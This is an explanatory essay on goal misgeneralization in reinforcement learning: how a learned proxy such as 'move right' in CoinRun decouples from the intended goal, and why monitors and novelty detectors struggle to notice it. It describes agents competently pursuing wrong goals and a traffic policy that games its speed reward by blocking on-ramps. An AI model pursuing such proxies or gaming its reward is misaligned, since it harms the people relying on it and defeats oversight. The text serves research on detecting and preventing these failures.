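# Knowing which correlation to monitor when a learned proxy decouples from the intended goal

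## What does it mean for a learned proxy to decouple from the intended goal?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It can happen because training covers only a limited range of situations, and within that range several goals may call for the same behaviour. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve. A proxy goal is a different goal that fits the training experience equally well. A system that has learned the proxy goal scores just as highly as one that has learned the intended goal, so the designers cannot tell from the scores which goal it learned. The proxy goal decouples from the intended goal when circumstances change so that the two call for different behaviour. A system that has learned the proxy goal then competently does the wrong thing.

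Most research on the problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. The problem can occur even when the reward is well written. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. In the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, which is what its designers want.

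### The CoinRun experiments

That example comes from CoinRun, one of 16 simple video games in the Procgen suite. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite to measure how well agents handle levels they have not met before. In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding saws, pacing enemies and chasms. A program generates the levels, so an agent trained on enough of them has to learn to play the game rather than memorise routes.

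Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels. Touching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the episode. In every training level, the coin stood next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still cleared the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

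The coin still had at least some influence on the trained agent's behaviour, because the agent missed it less often than the researchers calculated it would miss an invisible coin. The failure was also fairly easy to prevent. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably in the tests.

An agent can remain competent when its learned proxy decouples from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately, as capability failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference more clearly with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot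 that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot through an obstacle course and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. It would have avoided the negative reward by standing still, so a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a broken one.

There is a formal version of the distinction. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$ through the environment: that an agent pursuing some goal produced it, with probability $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, or that a mechanical rule with no goal did, with probability $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average. They checked this on paths of their own construction in a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be came out as goal-directed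 with probability 0.9999, and a path that wandered about lost came out at 0.0674. But a path to the correct goal also came out at 0.9999. The comparison picks out competence, and only the low reward shows that the goal was wrong. (The researchers also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.)

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. They say the ambiguity arises because two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on the training data but differ on new data. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in preferences and on chance, such as the random starting values.

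### What a proxy can be

A visible feature is the easiest kind of proxy to picture. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training target was always both yellow and a diagonal line, so the agent could have learned to pursue either the colour or the shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (over 102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

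Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 108 agents trained to reach objects of a given colour and shape, and tested each on 276 pairings of objects. Shape tended to drive the choice more strongly than colour, so a monitor can't simply watch colour. Values learned in a first stage of training also persisted through a second, and reversing the two stages could change what the agent ended up preferring. Guessing the proxy from a list of the features present in training therefore looks unreliable, even in toy mazes.

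A proxy can also be an instrumental sub-goal, a step towards the intended goal that the agent comes to pursue for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering keys nearly always helped. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. They suggest that keys made an attractive proxy because the agent makes progress towards them more often than towards the reward itself.

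Shah and colleagues report a similar case in which an agent earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes of the otherwise unchanged game, the agent often made shields useless by destroying all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

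The CoinRun agent's proxy seems to be a habit of action. Its behaviour in the tests fits "go to the wall" as well as "move right", because a solid wall stops a rightward run. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached it. The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy during training. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. One network trained on one correct reward therefore contained two different proxies for the coin.

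"Move right" is a hard proxy to monitor because it is something the agent does, and no object in the image corresponds to it. Someone who suspects that the agent is chasing a yellow object can look for yellow objects, and someone who suspects that it is chasing the wall can measure the distance between wall and coin. In ordinary CoinRun levels, measuring that distance would work, but only because the wall stands where rightward runs end. Language models can also learn proxies that consist of a behavior. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked arithmetic examples with exactly two unknown quantities each, in which the model asks the user for the missing values. When given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

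Agents can create the misleading correlation themselves. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a coloured signal at the start shows which of two goals is the right one. Once an agent has settled on one route per colour, its location tells it where to go, and it no longer needs to remember the signal. The researchers then added a patch of ice that pushed agents from one route to the other. Performance dropped, even though every position the agents slipped into was possible in the original maze. The researchers call this effect policy confounding, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five other studies with evidence of it. In CoinRun, by contrast, the experimenters created the correlation by where they placed the coin. The maze is more worrying for a monitor because an agent can fail in a familiar place if it got there by an unfamiliar route.

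### The formal definition

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. Most shifts have nothing to do with proxies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) singles out the ones that do, in order to develop a training method that makes goal misgeneralization rarer.

They start from a level $\theta$, one concrete situation such as a CoinRun level with its platforms and coin in place. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every step the agent takes. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy goal, and let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward, measured by $R$ and with later rewards discounted, that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the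 intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing, for a constant $C \geq 0$, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of what the intended goal allows:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi';\theta).$$

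In a distinguishing situation, the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and $C$ sets how much intended reward an agent must lose by pursuing the proxy. If the coin sits on a high ledge away from the rightward route, the best run to the right collects 0 of the 10 available points, so the level is distinguishing for any $C$ below 10 (ignoring the discount). If the coin has moved but lies in a passage that every rightward run must cross, the agent picks it up anyway, and the level is non-distinguishing. So "the coin has moved" only roughly describes the dangerous change.

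A distribution shift is proxy-distinguishing if it makes distinguishing levels more common. Let $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ be the distribution of training levels and $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ the distribution of deployment levels. A training level is $C$-distinguishing with probability $\alpha$, a deployment level is $C$-distinguishing with a higher probability $\beta$, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous combination is $\alpha$ near zero and $\beta$ near one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the original experiments of Langosco and colleagues are the case $\alpha = 0$, where training contains no distinguishing levels.

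The definition doesn't depend on the size of the change between $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ and $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$. Deployment levels might look nothing like training levels and still all be non-distinguishing, or look almost the same and nearly all be distinguishing. Sorting levels this way requires knowing the proxy $\tilde{R}$, which designers don't know in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume the proxy is known, but their method must be able to train on the distinguishing levels it finds, with a reliable reward on those levels. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they say other assumptions may be necessary, and point to work on agents that ask an expert for help.

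### The monitoring problem

A monitor is a separate check on the system that runs during deployment and raises an alarm when something has gone wrong. In CoinRun, moving the coin from the end of the level to a ledge halfway along is a harmful shift, because the agent then does worse at the intended goal. Changing the background colour is a benign shift, because the agent still plays as well as before. A useful monitor raises an alarm when the coin moves but not when the background colour changes.

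| What changes | Alarm before the agent passes the coin | No alarm, or an alarm too late |
|---|---|---|
| The coin moves off the agent's route | Correct alarm | Miss |
| The background changes colour and play is unaffected | False alarm | Correct silence |

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the proxy goal and the intended goal have not decoupled. A miss is a decoupling that the monitor fails to report in time. It is hard to keep both errors low, although a monitor could avoid all misses by always raising an alarm, or all false alarms by never raising one. Pixel differences are a poor guide for this pair of changes, because the harmless one can alter most of the image while the harmful one moves a single small object.

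In the benign case, the new background colour has to be one that never appeared in training, because Procgen already varies its backgrounds from level to level, as Cobbe and colleagues explain. It also has to leave the agent's skill intact, which is not guaranteed. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a single background and tested them on unseen ones. Average scores fell from 9.2 to 5.18 in Heist, a Procgen game about stealing a gem from behind locks, and from 5.63 to 0.87 in Chaser, which resembles Pac-Man. These drops are probably larger than a normally trained CoinRun agent would suffer, because Procgen usually trains agents on many backgrounds. If a new background does break the agent's play, the shift is harmful but involves no decoupling, so an alarm would count as false by the definition above, though the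 operator would probably still want it.

Watching the reward, the most obvious way to monitor the agent, would detect the failure too late. In CoinRun the reward is zero until the agent touches the coin, so a run that is about to miss the coin has the same reward record as one that is about to collect it. The records differ only after the agent has passed the coin. A monitor therefore has to use what is visible beforehand, and it may not have long, because CoinRun is only partially observable (as Ko and Ok note) and a moved coin may come into view shortly before the agent reaches it. Late detection does little harm when the agent misses a coin in a video game, but some failures can't be undone. In another of the environments that Shah and colleagues built, the agent earned reward by felling trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. In a version where trees could not grow back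 once all of them were gone, the agent felled every one.

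## What must a detector know to notice that two features have come apart?

A monitor that checks features one at a time can miss the breakdown of a correlation between two of them. Decoupling changes the features' joint distribution, which is the distribution of their values together. It can do so without changing either feature's marginal distribution, which is the distribution of that feature's values alone.

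### A shift that leaves each feature unchanged

Suppose two features, A and B, are each present in half of the episodes, both in training and in deployment. In training, A is present exactly when B is, but in deployment the two are independent.

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 50% | 25% |
| Only A present | 0% | 25% |
| Only B present | 0% | 25% |
| Neither present | 50% | 25% |

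A test on A alone cannot detect the change, however many episodes it covers, because the frequency of A is 50% in both training and deployment. The same is true of B. Yet the two features now differ in half of all episodes, and if the designers want A while the agent pursues B, the agent follows the wrong feature in every one of those. Someone who knows to compare A with B can detect the change easily, because no mismatch ever occurred in training and a single one is therefore enough. The chance of seeing no mismatch in five deployment episodes is 1 in 32.

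CoinRun is a less clean example because moving the coin to random places changes the distribution of its position as well as its correlation with the wall. A monitor that happened to track the coin's position would detect this change, but it would also flag a harmless one, such as shorter levels in which the coin and the wall move together.

A common way of classifying shifts leaves out changes in how features depend on each other. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of a text into semantic ones, which are related to the correct label, and background ones, which are not. In a film review, the words of praise are semantic and the talk of actors and plots is background. The scheme assumes that the two groups are independent of each other and classifies a shift by which group changes more, so it has no category for a change in the dependence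 between them. (A proxy that predicts the label in training counts as semantic by this definition, so it ends up in the same group as the features that actually make the label right.)

### The cost of not knowing the pair

Real correlations usually weaken rather than vanish. Suppose the correlation between two roughly normal features falls from 0.9 in training to 0.6 in deployment. Fisher's z-test converts a correlation $\rho$ into $\operatorname{artanh}\rho$, which is convenient because the estimate from $n$ independent episodes then varies with a variance of about $1/(n-3)$ whatever the correlation is. To detect the fall with 80% probability, the test needs about

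$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{0.8}}{\operatorname{artanh} 0.9 - \operatorname{artanh} 0.6}\right)^2$$

episodes, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. The denominator is 0.779. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the numerator is 2.80, and the answer is 16 episodes.

That requirement assumes the designers know which pair to watch. If they don't, they can test every pair, and 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs. The simplest way to keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Each test is then allowed a false-alarm probability of about $10^{-7}$, which raises the numerator to 6.17 and the requirement to 66 episodes. If the designers can measure the intended goal but don't know what the proxy is, they only have to test the goal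 against the 999 other features.

| What the designers know | Pairs to test | False-alarm probability per test | Episodes needed | Harmless changes, if 1% of the other pairs change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1 | 0.05 | 16 | 0 |
| Only the intended goal | 999 | 0.00005 | 43 | about 10 |
| Neither | 499,500 | 0.0000001 | 66 | about 5,000 |

These figures assume a two-sided test and a training set so large that the old correlation is practically exact. If there were only as many training episodes as deployment episodes, the 16 would become 29 and the 66 would become 129. Searching more features takes surprisingly few extra episodes, because the threshold rises slowly as the number of tests grows. With the large training set, a million features would still need only about 116 episodes.

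The larger problem with searching every pair is that the search also finds real changes that don't matter. If 1% of the pairs change in this way in deployment, that is about 5,000 pairs. With 66 episodes, the search would find about 4,000 of them if their changes are as large as the one that matters, and with more episodes it would find nearly all of them. The one change that matters is somewhere on the same list. Correcting for multiple testing doesn't remove the others, because they aren't statistical errors. The 1% assumption is plausible because each feature belongs to 999 pairs, so five features that changed their relation to all the others would be enough.

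Harmless but statistically real changes turn up in practice even where nobody expects any. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although both sets supposedly come from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the difference had a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the corrected threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. It did no noticeable harm to a classifier's accuracy. When they split photographs of objects by viewing angle, the tests correctly detected a clear difference that didn't hurt the classifier either. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they needed correct labels for some of the new images in addition to the tests.

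Knowing the intended goal therefore saves relatively little time but a lot of sorting. Ten candidate changes are few enough for a person to examine. The saving depends on the monitor being able to measure the intended goal, which is easy for a coin in a video game but hard for most of what people want from AI systems.

Both calculations also take for granted that someone has already extracted the features. A camera image arrives as pixels, and no pixel is the position of the coin. MNIST's small images of 28 by 28 pixels already contain 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a list of the pairs whose correlation had changed would not reveal which objects had come apart. To catch a proxy such as "move right", the list would also need features that describe the agent's behaviour. If the list of features leaves out either half of the pair, more episodes won't help. (Comparing the outputs of several trained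 models, instead of features, avoids this step.)

### Batches and single episodes

All these tests need a batch of episodes. An agent that is supposed to stop and ask for help has to decide about the episode it is in, and a gradual weakening of a correlation is much harder to detect from one episode. If the same two features are scaled to have a variance of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 in training and 0.89 in deployment. A monitor that checks only this pair and flags differences beyond 1.96 training standard deviations raises an alarm in 5% of training episodes and 33% of deployment episodes. A monitor that searches all 499,500 pairs has to raise the limit to 5.33 standard deviations to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of training episodes, and the pair that matters then exceeds it in fewer than 1% of deployment episodes.

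A batch alarm also can't tell an agent whether the features disagree in a particular episode. In the example with A and B, the alarm correctly detects that the two features no longer go together, but they still match by chance in half of the episodes. An agent that asked for help in every episode after the alarm would waste half of its requests. It would also have acted without help in every episode in the batch, which would have been too many for the agent that cut down every tree.

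A detector can also need much larger batches than the calculation for one clean pair suggests. Rabanser and colleagues applied ten kinds of artificial shift, including added noise, rotations and the removal of one class, to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Their best method fed the images through an already trained classifier and tested each of its output probabilities for a change in distribution. On average it detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, and 79% from 10,000.

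That method has a weakness that matters more here than in their experiments. It reduces an image to a few numbers, and they acknowledge that it is easy to construct shifts that change the images but not those numbers. They speculate that such shifts are extremely unlikely unless an adversary causes them. With a learned proxy, though, they can arise without one. If a classifier has learned to rely entirely on B, its outputs have the same distribution in deployment as in training, because B is equally common in both. No number of images will then reveal the change. A monitor for proxies probably shouldn't rely solely on the outputs of the system that may have learned one.

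### Limits on detectors that know nothing about the shift

There are proofs that no detector can catch every kind of unusual input, so a designer can't rely on one to avoid listing features and testing them in pairs. The simplest proof is in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021). It covers any detector that computes one number from one input and uses that number to decide whether to raise an alarm, even if the detector has perfect knowledge of the training distribution. If some different inputs receive the same number, one can construct a new distribution by moving probability among those inputs. The distribution of the numbers stays the same, so the detector flags new inputs exactly as often as training inputs, which is no better than guessing.

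In the example with A and B, suppose the detector scores each episode by the probability that its combination of features had in training. "Both present" and "neither present" each had a probability of 50%. If every deployment episode had both features present, each would still score 50% and the detector would raise no alarm, even though the distribution had changed. But it would flag every mismatched episode, because mismatches had a probability of zero in training. The proof is therefore compatible with detecting decoupling. It shows that every detector trades sensitivity to some shifts against sensitivity to others, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers have to specify which shifts they care about.

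The most powerful test for one particular shift uses the ratio of an input's probability under the training distribution to its probability under the new one. To calculate that ratio, the designer has to know what the new distribution looks like. Zhang and colleagues show that an inaccurate model of the training data can even detect the shift better than a perfect one if its errors happen to resemble this ratio.

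Their result concerns worst cases and leaves open how well a general detector notices an ordinary decoupling. For the 1,000 normal features, a detector with a perfect model of the training distribution would score each episode by its squared distance from the training average, suitably scaled. In training, that score averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If one pair, independent of all the other features, falls from a correlation of 0.9 to 0.6, the average score rises by 2.8. To notice this rise with 80% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would need about 1,900 episodes, roughly thirty times as many as the search through all pairs. It needs so many because the other 998 features add noise to the score but no information about the change. Real detectors also have imperfect models of the training data, which makes detection harder.

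Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether more training data could solve the problem. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on data from the training distribution, approaches the best available decision rule as the data grow. It must do so at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration. If every combination is allowed, detection isn't learnable for any non-trivial family of rules, because the same input can be either familiar or novel, and no rule can classify it correctly in both cases.

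Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, detection is unlearnable for any family of rules that has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension) and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. In ordinary classification, limited capacity normally makes learning possible. For fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if there are finitely many possible inputs. They obtain similar impossibility results for AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above novel ones.

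Their positive results require limits on which distributions can occur. If there are only finitely many possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can come as close as desired to the best performance on both familiar inputs and every allowed kind of novel input. They say this makes detection learnable for images whose labels and style both differ clearly from the training images. A level with a moved coin is nearly the opposite case, since it contains the same objects in the same style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard that doesn't require one rate of improvement for all distributions. These results concern detecting novelty in general, which isn't what a monitor for proxies has to do.

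### A bound on the loss from any departure

If a system stays close enough to situations in which a correlation held, the correlation's breakdown can do only limited damage. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to identify which two features were correlated. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a version of it for reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote but does badly by what they wanted. Their setting differs importantly from goal misgeneralization because the proxy is the written reward, which everyone can read, and the unknown is the true reward.

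The main example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The true reward is short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation under human driving didn't show what would happen if cars did.

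The bound compares a new policy with a base policy, such as human-like driving. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time (with later steps discounted) that it spends in each combination $x$ of state and action. Write $\mu_0(x)$ for the base policy's share and $\mu(x)$ for the new policy's. Let $\Delta$ be the change in average true reward from the base policy to the new one, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ the change in average proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and $D$ a measure of how far the new policy departs from it. Then

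$$\Delta \geq \frac{\tilde{\Delta} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}.$$

The square root is a penalty for departing from the base policy, and it shrinks as the correlation gets stronger. The departure $D$ is the chi-squared divergence,

$$D = \sum_x \frac{(\mu(x) - \mu_0(x))^2}{\mu_0(x)},$$

which is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows quickly when the new policy spends time in combinations that were rare before.

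The theorem assumes that the correlation $r$ is positive and that the new policy enters only combinations of state and action that the base policy also enters. Calculating the bound also requires a value for $r$, which means knowing the true reward for at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

To prove the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root of the product of its variance and the divergence. Rearranging gives the bound.

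Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems on the proxy reward with a penalty for departing from the base policy, and this worked well in their experiments. In the traffic simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands). Training without the penalty lowered it to −57.38, and training with the chi-squared penalty raised it to −1.15. In a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, the corresponding figures were −72.6, −599.0 and −47.6. The penalty has to apply to the situations a policy reaches. When it applied only to the choice of action in each situation, as is usual in training language models, the insulin policy did slightly worse than the base policy (−74.8), because small changes in dosing add up to very different glucose levels. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward, so someone without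 access to the true reward might do worse.

For a hidden proxy, the written proxy reward in the formula is no use. But the same inequality applied to the true reward alone gives a cruder bound that contains neither the proxy nor $r$:

$$-\Delta \leq \sqrt{D}.$$

The loss of true reward, in standard deviations, is at most the square root of the divergence between two distributions over states and actions. The argument depends only on comparing these distributions, so it should also apply to an unchanged policy in a changed environment. In principle, a monitor could then measure the total divergence from training and raise an alarm when the upper bound on the loss became too large, without the proxy being identified.

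The bound is very conservative because Cauchy–Schwarz covers the worst case, in which the whole departure goes in the most damaging direction, and most departures don't. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any $r$ between 0 and 1 there are environments in which some policy improves on the base policy by both rewards without entering any new combination, yet their bound is zero or below for every policy. The bound also assumes that the policy enters no new combinations. If the proxy and the intended goal always matched in training, every mismatch is a new combination, and the bound doesn't apply.

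Suppose that in training an agent reaches the wall in half of its episodes and collects the coin in half, and that the two outcomes agree 95% of the time (a correlation of 0.9). Treat each episode as a single state. In deployment the agent reaches the wall as often as before but never collects the coin. The divergence is 9.5, so the bound allows a loss of up to 3.1 standard deviations, while the actual loss is 1. Now suppose instead that the coin and wall outcomes stay as they were in training, but a background colour that appeared in a tenth of the training episodes appears in every deployment episode. The divergence is 9, the bound allows a loss of up to 3.0 standard deviations, and the actual loss is zero. A monitor that measured total departure from training would give these two shifts almost the same score.

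## How well do general novelty detectors notice the change that matters?

The novelty detectors that engineers use are easier to compute than a measure of total departure from training, but they capture less. They reduce each input to a single number, usually with a neural network, and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. They are attractive here because engineers can use them without knowing what the proxy is. In CoinRun, however, no detector researchers have tried has clearly beaten asking for help at random moments. In tests on language models, one of the better detectors flagged nearly every harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language.

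### How the detectors score an input

The cheapest detectors use the monitored system's own output. A classifier or a policy computes a raw number, the logit, for each option it can choose. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If even the largest probability is small, the system's prediction is uncertain, and the detector treats this as a sign of novelty. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, serves the same purpose because it is highest when the probabilities are equal. Some detectors use the largest logit instead. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two inputs can have the same probabilities but different largest logits.

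Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, which are usually the activations in the last layer before the output. The designers fit a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to the features of the training inputs. A new input with features $e$ then gets the score

$$D^2(e) = (e-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to departures in directions where the training inputs hardly varied. For classifiers, a common version fits a separate mean for each class and uses the distance to the nearest mean.

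Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) also measures a distance, but it trains a separate network to do so. The network learns to map the training inputs into as small a sphere as possible, and a new input's score is its distance from the sphere's centre.

For text, a detector can use perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text of $T$ tokens is

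$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

A model that gave each token in a text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10 on that text. Text unlike the training text is harder to predict and tends to have a higher perplexity.

| Detector | What a high score means | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Output uncertainty | The system's probabilities are spread over several options | Outputs on training inputs, to set the threshold |
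| Mahalanobis distance | The features lie far from the training average | Training inputs and a network that extracts features |
| Deep SVDD | The input lands far from the centre of the sphere | Training inputs, to fit a separate network |
| Perplexity | The text is hard to predict | Training text and a language model |

Output uncertainty depends on the system that may have learned the proxy. An agent that has learned to move right has a clear best action wherever the coin is, so moving the coin won't necessarily make its action probabilities more even.

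### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested such detectors on the moved coin in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a weak agent in ordinary levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and an expert agent in levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played in levels with randomly placed coins. At every time step, a detector decided whether the weak agent acted alone or asked the expert to choose the action for that step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels.

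Trinh and colleagues varied each method's threshold and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help, measured as the share of time steps on which the weak agent asked. Asking takes up a supervisor's time, but how much that matters depends on the application, so they didn't subtract a penalty for it from the reward.

The first five scores tested were the probability and logit of the weak agent's most likely action, the probability and logit of the action it actually took, and the entropy of its action probabilities. The two actions can differ because the policy chooses partly by chance. All five methods did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and there was no significant difference between them.

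The timing of the requests was much less encouraging. The agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that, at the wall, the agent detects that the level isn't ending with a high reward as it used to. A simpler explanation could also be that the wall with nothing to collect was a new situation for the policy, because in training, reaching the end meant touching the coin, which ended the episode. An observer would see running past a coin on a ledge as new too, but for the policy it may have resembled an ordinary run to the right.

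The thresholds provide a further clue. Trinh and colleagues set them from the scores in ordinary levels, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile would make the agent ask in 20% of ordinary time steps. In the levels with moved coins, each threshold produced very nearly the same rate of asking as in training. If the moved coins had made the agent generally less certain, it would have asked more often. So the overall distribution of its uncertainty hardly changed, even though its success at the task did. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the expert's help also changed which situations the agent got into.)

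Trinh and colleagues then applied Deep SVDD to the agent's observations, hoping it would immediately detect a coin in the middle of a level. One version scored the raw image, and the other scored the activations in the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's policy network (the latent representation). The latent version clearly outperformed the action-based scores, while the raw-image version did only barely better. The researchers suggest that the raw-image version struggled because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the background pattern, the ground and the monsters.

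Trinh and colleagues also compared both versions of Deep SVDD with a random baseline, which asks for help with a fixed probability at every time step, whatever is on the screen. The baseline did significantly better than the action-based scores and about as well as both versions of Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect that random requests do well because many of them come early in the level, before the agent has missed the coin. The latent version of Deep SVDD also spread its requests over the whole level, and they found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the action-based scores therefore probably came from asking earlier, an advantage that random requests share.

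Improvement over no help is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. An expert's action is useful at almost any moment, so an agent that occasionally asks for help will collect more coins whatever rule decides when it asks. Studies of this kind need a random baseline. Without it, the five action-based scores would have looked like a success.

### What a detector trained on the new levels does

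To find out how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues estimated the best achievable performance with two controllers, which they called "skylines". At every step, each controller chooses between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Both learned to do so in the levels with moved coins, an advantage a real monitor wouldn't have. One controller received the raw image and the other the weak agent's latent representation.

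Both controllers did far better than every other method, including the random baseline. They even beat the expert playing alone on the kind of level it had trained on, so the expert was evidently imperfect and the two agents had complementary strengths. But the controllers requested help at very different times.

| Input to the controller | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
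|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's latent representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller with the raw image asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. As far as the researchers could tell, the one with the latent representation didn't respond to the coin's location. It tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. In a sizeable share of its training levels the coin lay on a ledge, so asking there was a good strategy for a controller that couldn't locate coins, and it had in effect learned to use ledges as a proxy for the coin.

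Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, so any unsupervised method for asking for help built on such an agent will be fundamentally limited. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The controller's behaviour shows that ledges were enough for a high score, but the agent's internal state could still have contained information about the coin that was faint or hard to extract. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had at least some influence on the agents they trained. Still, a faint signal would be of little use to a detector that isn't designed to look for it.

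The result for the raw image seems more important. A controller could learn to use the information about the coin, so the image must have contained it. Deep SVDD received the same kind of image, but nothing made it give a few yellow pixels more weight than a new arrangement of monsters. The controller learned that the coin's position mattered from the reward in the new levels.

### A follow-up in which the mentor takes over

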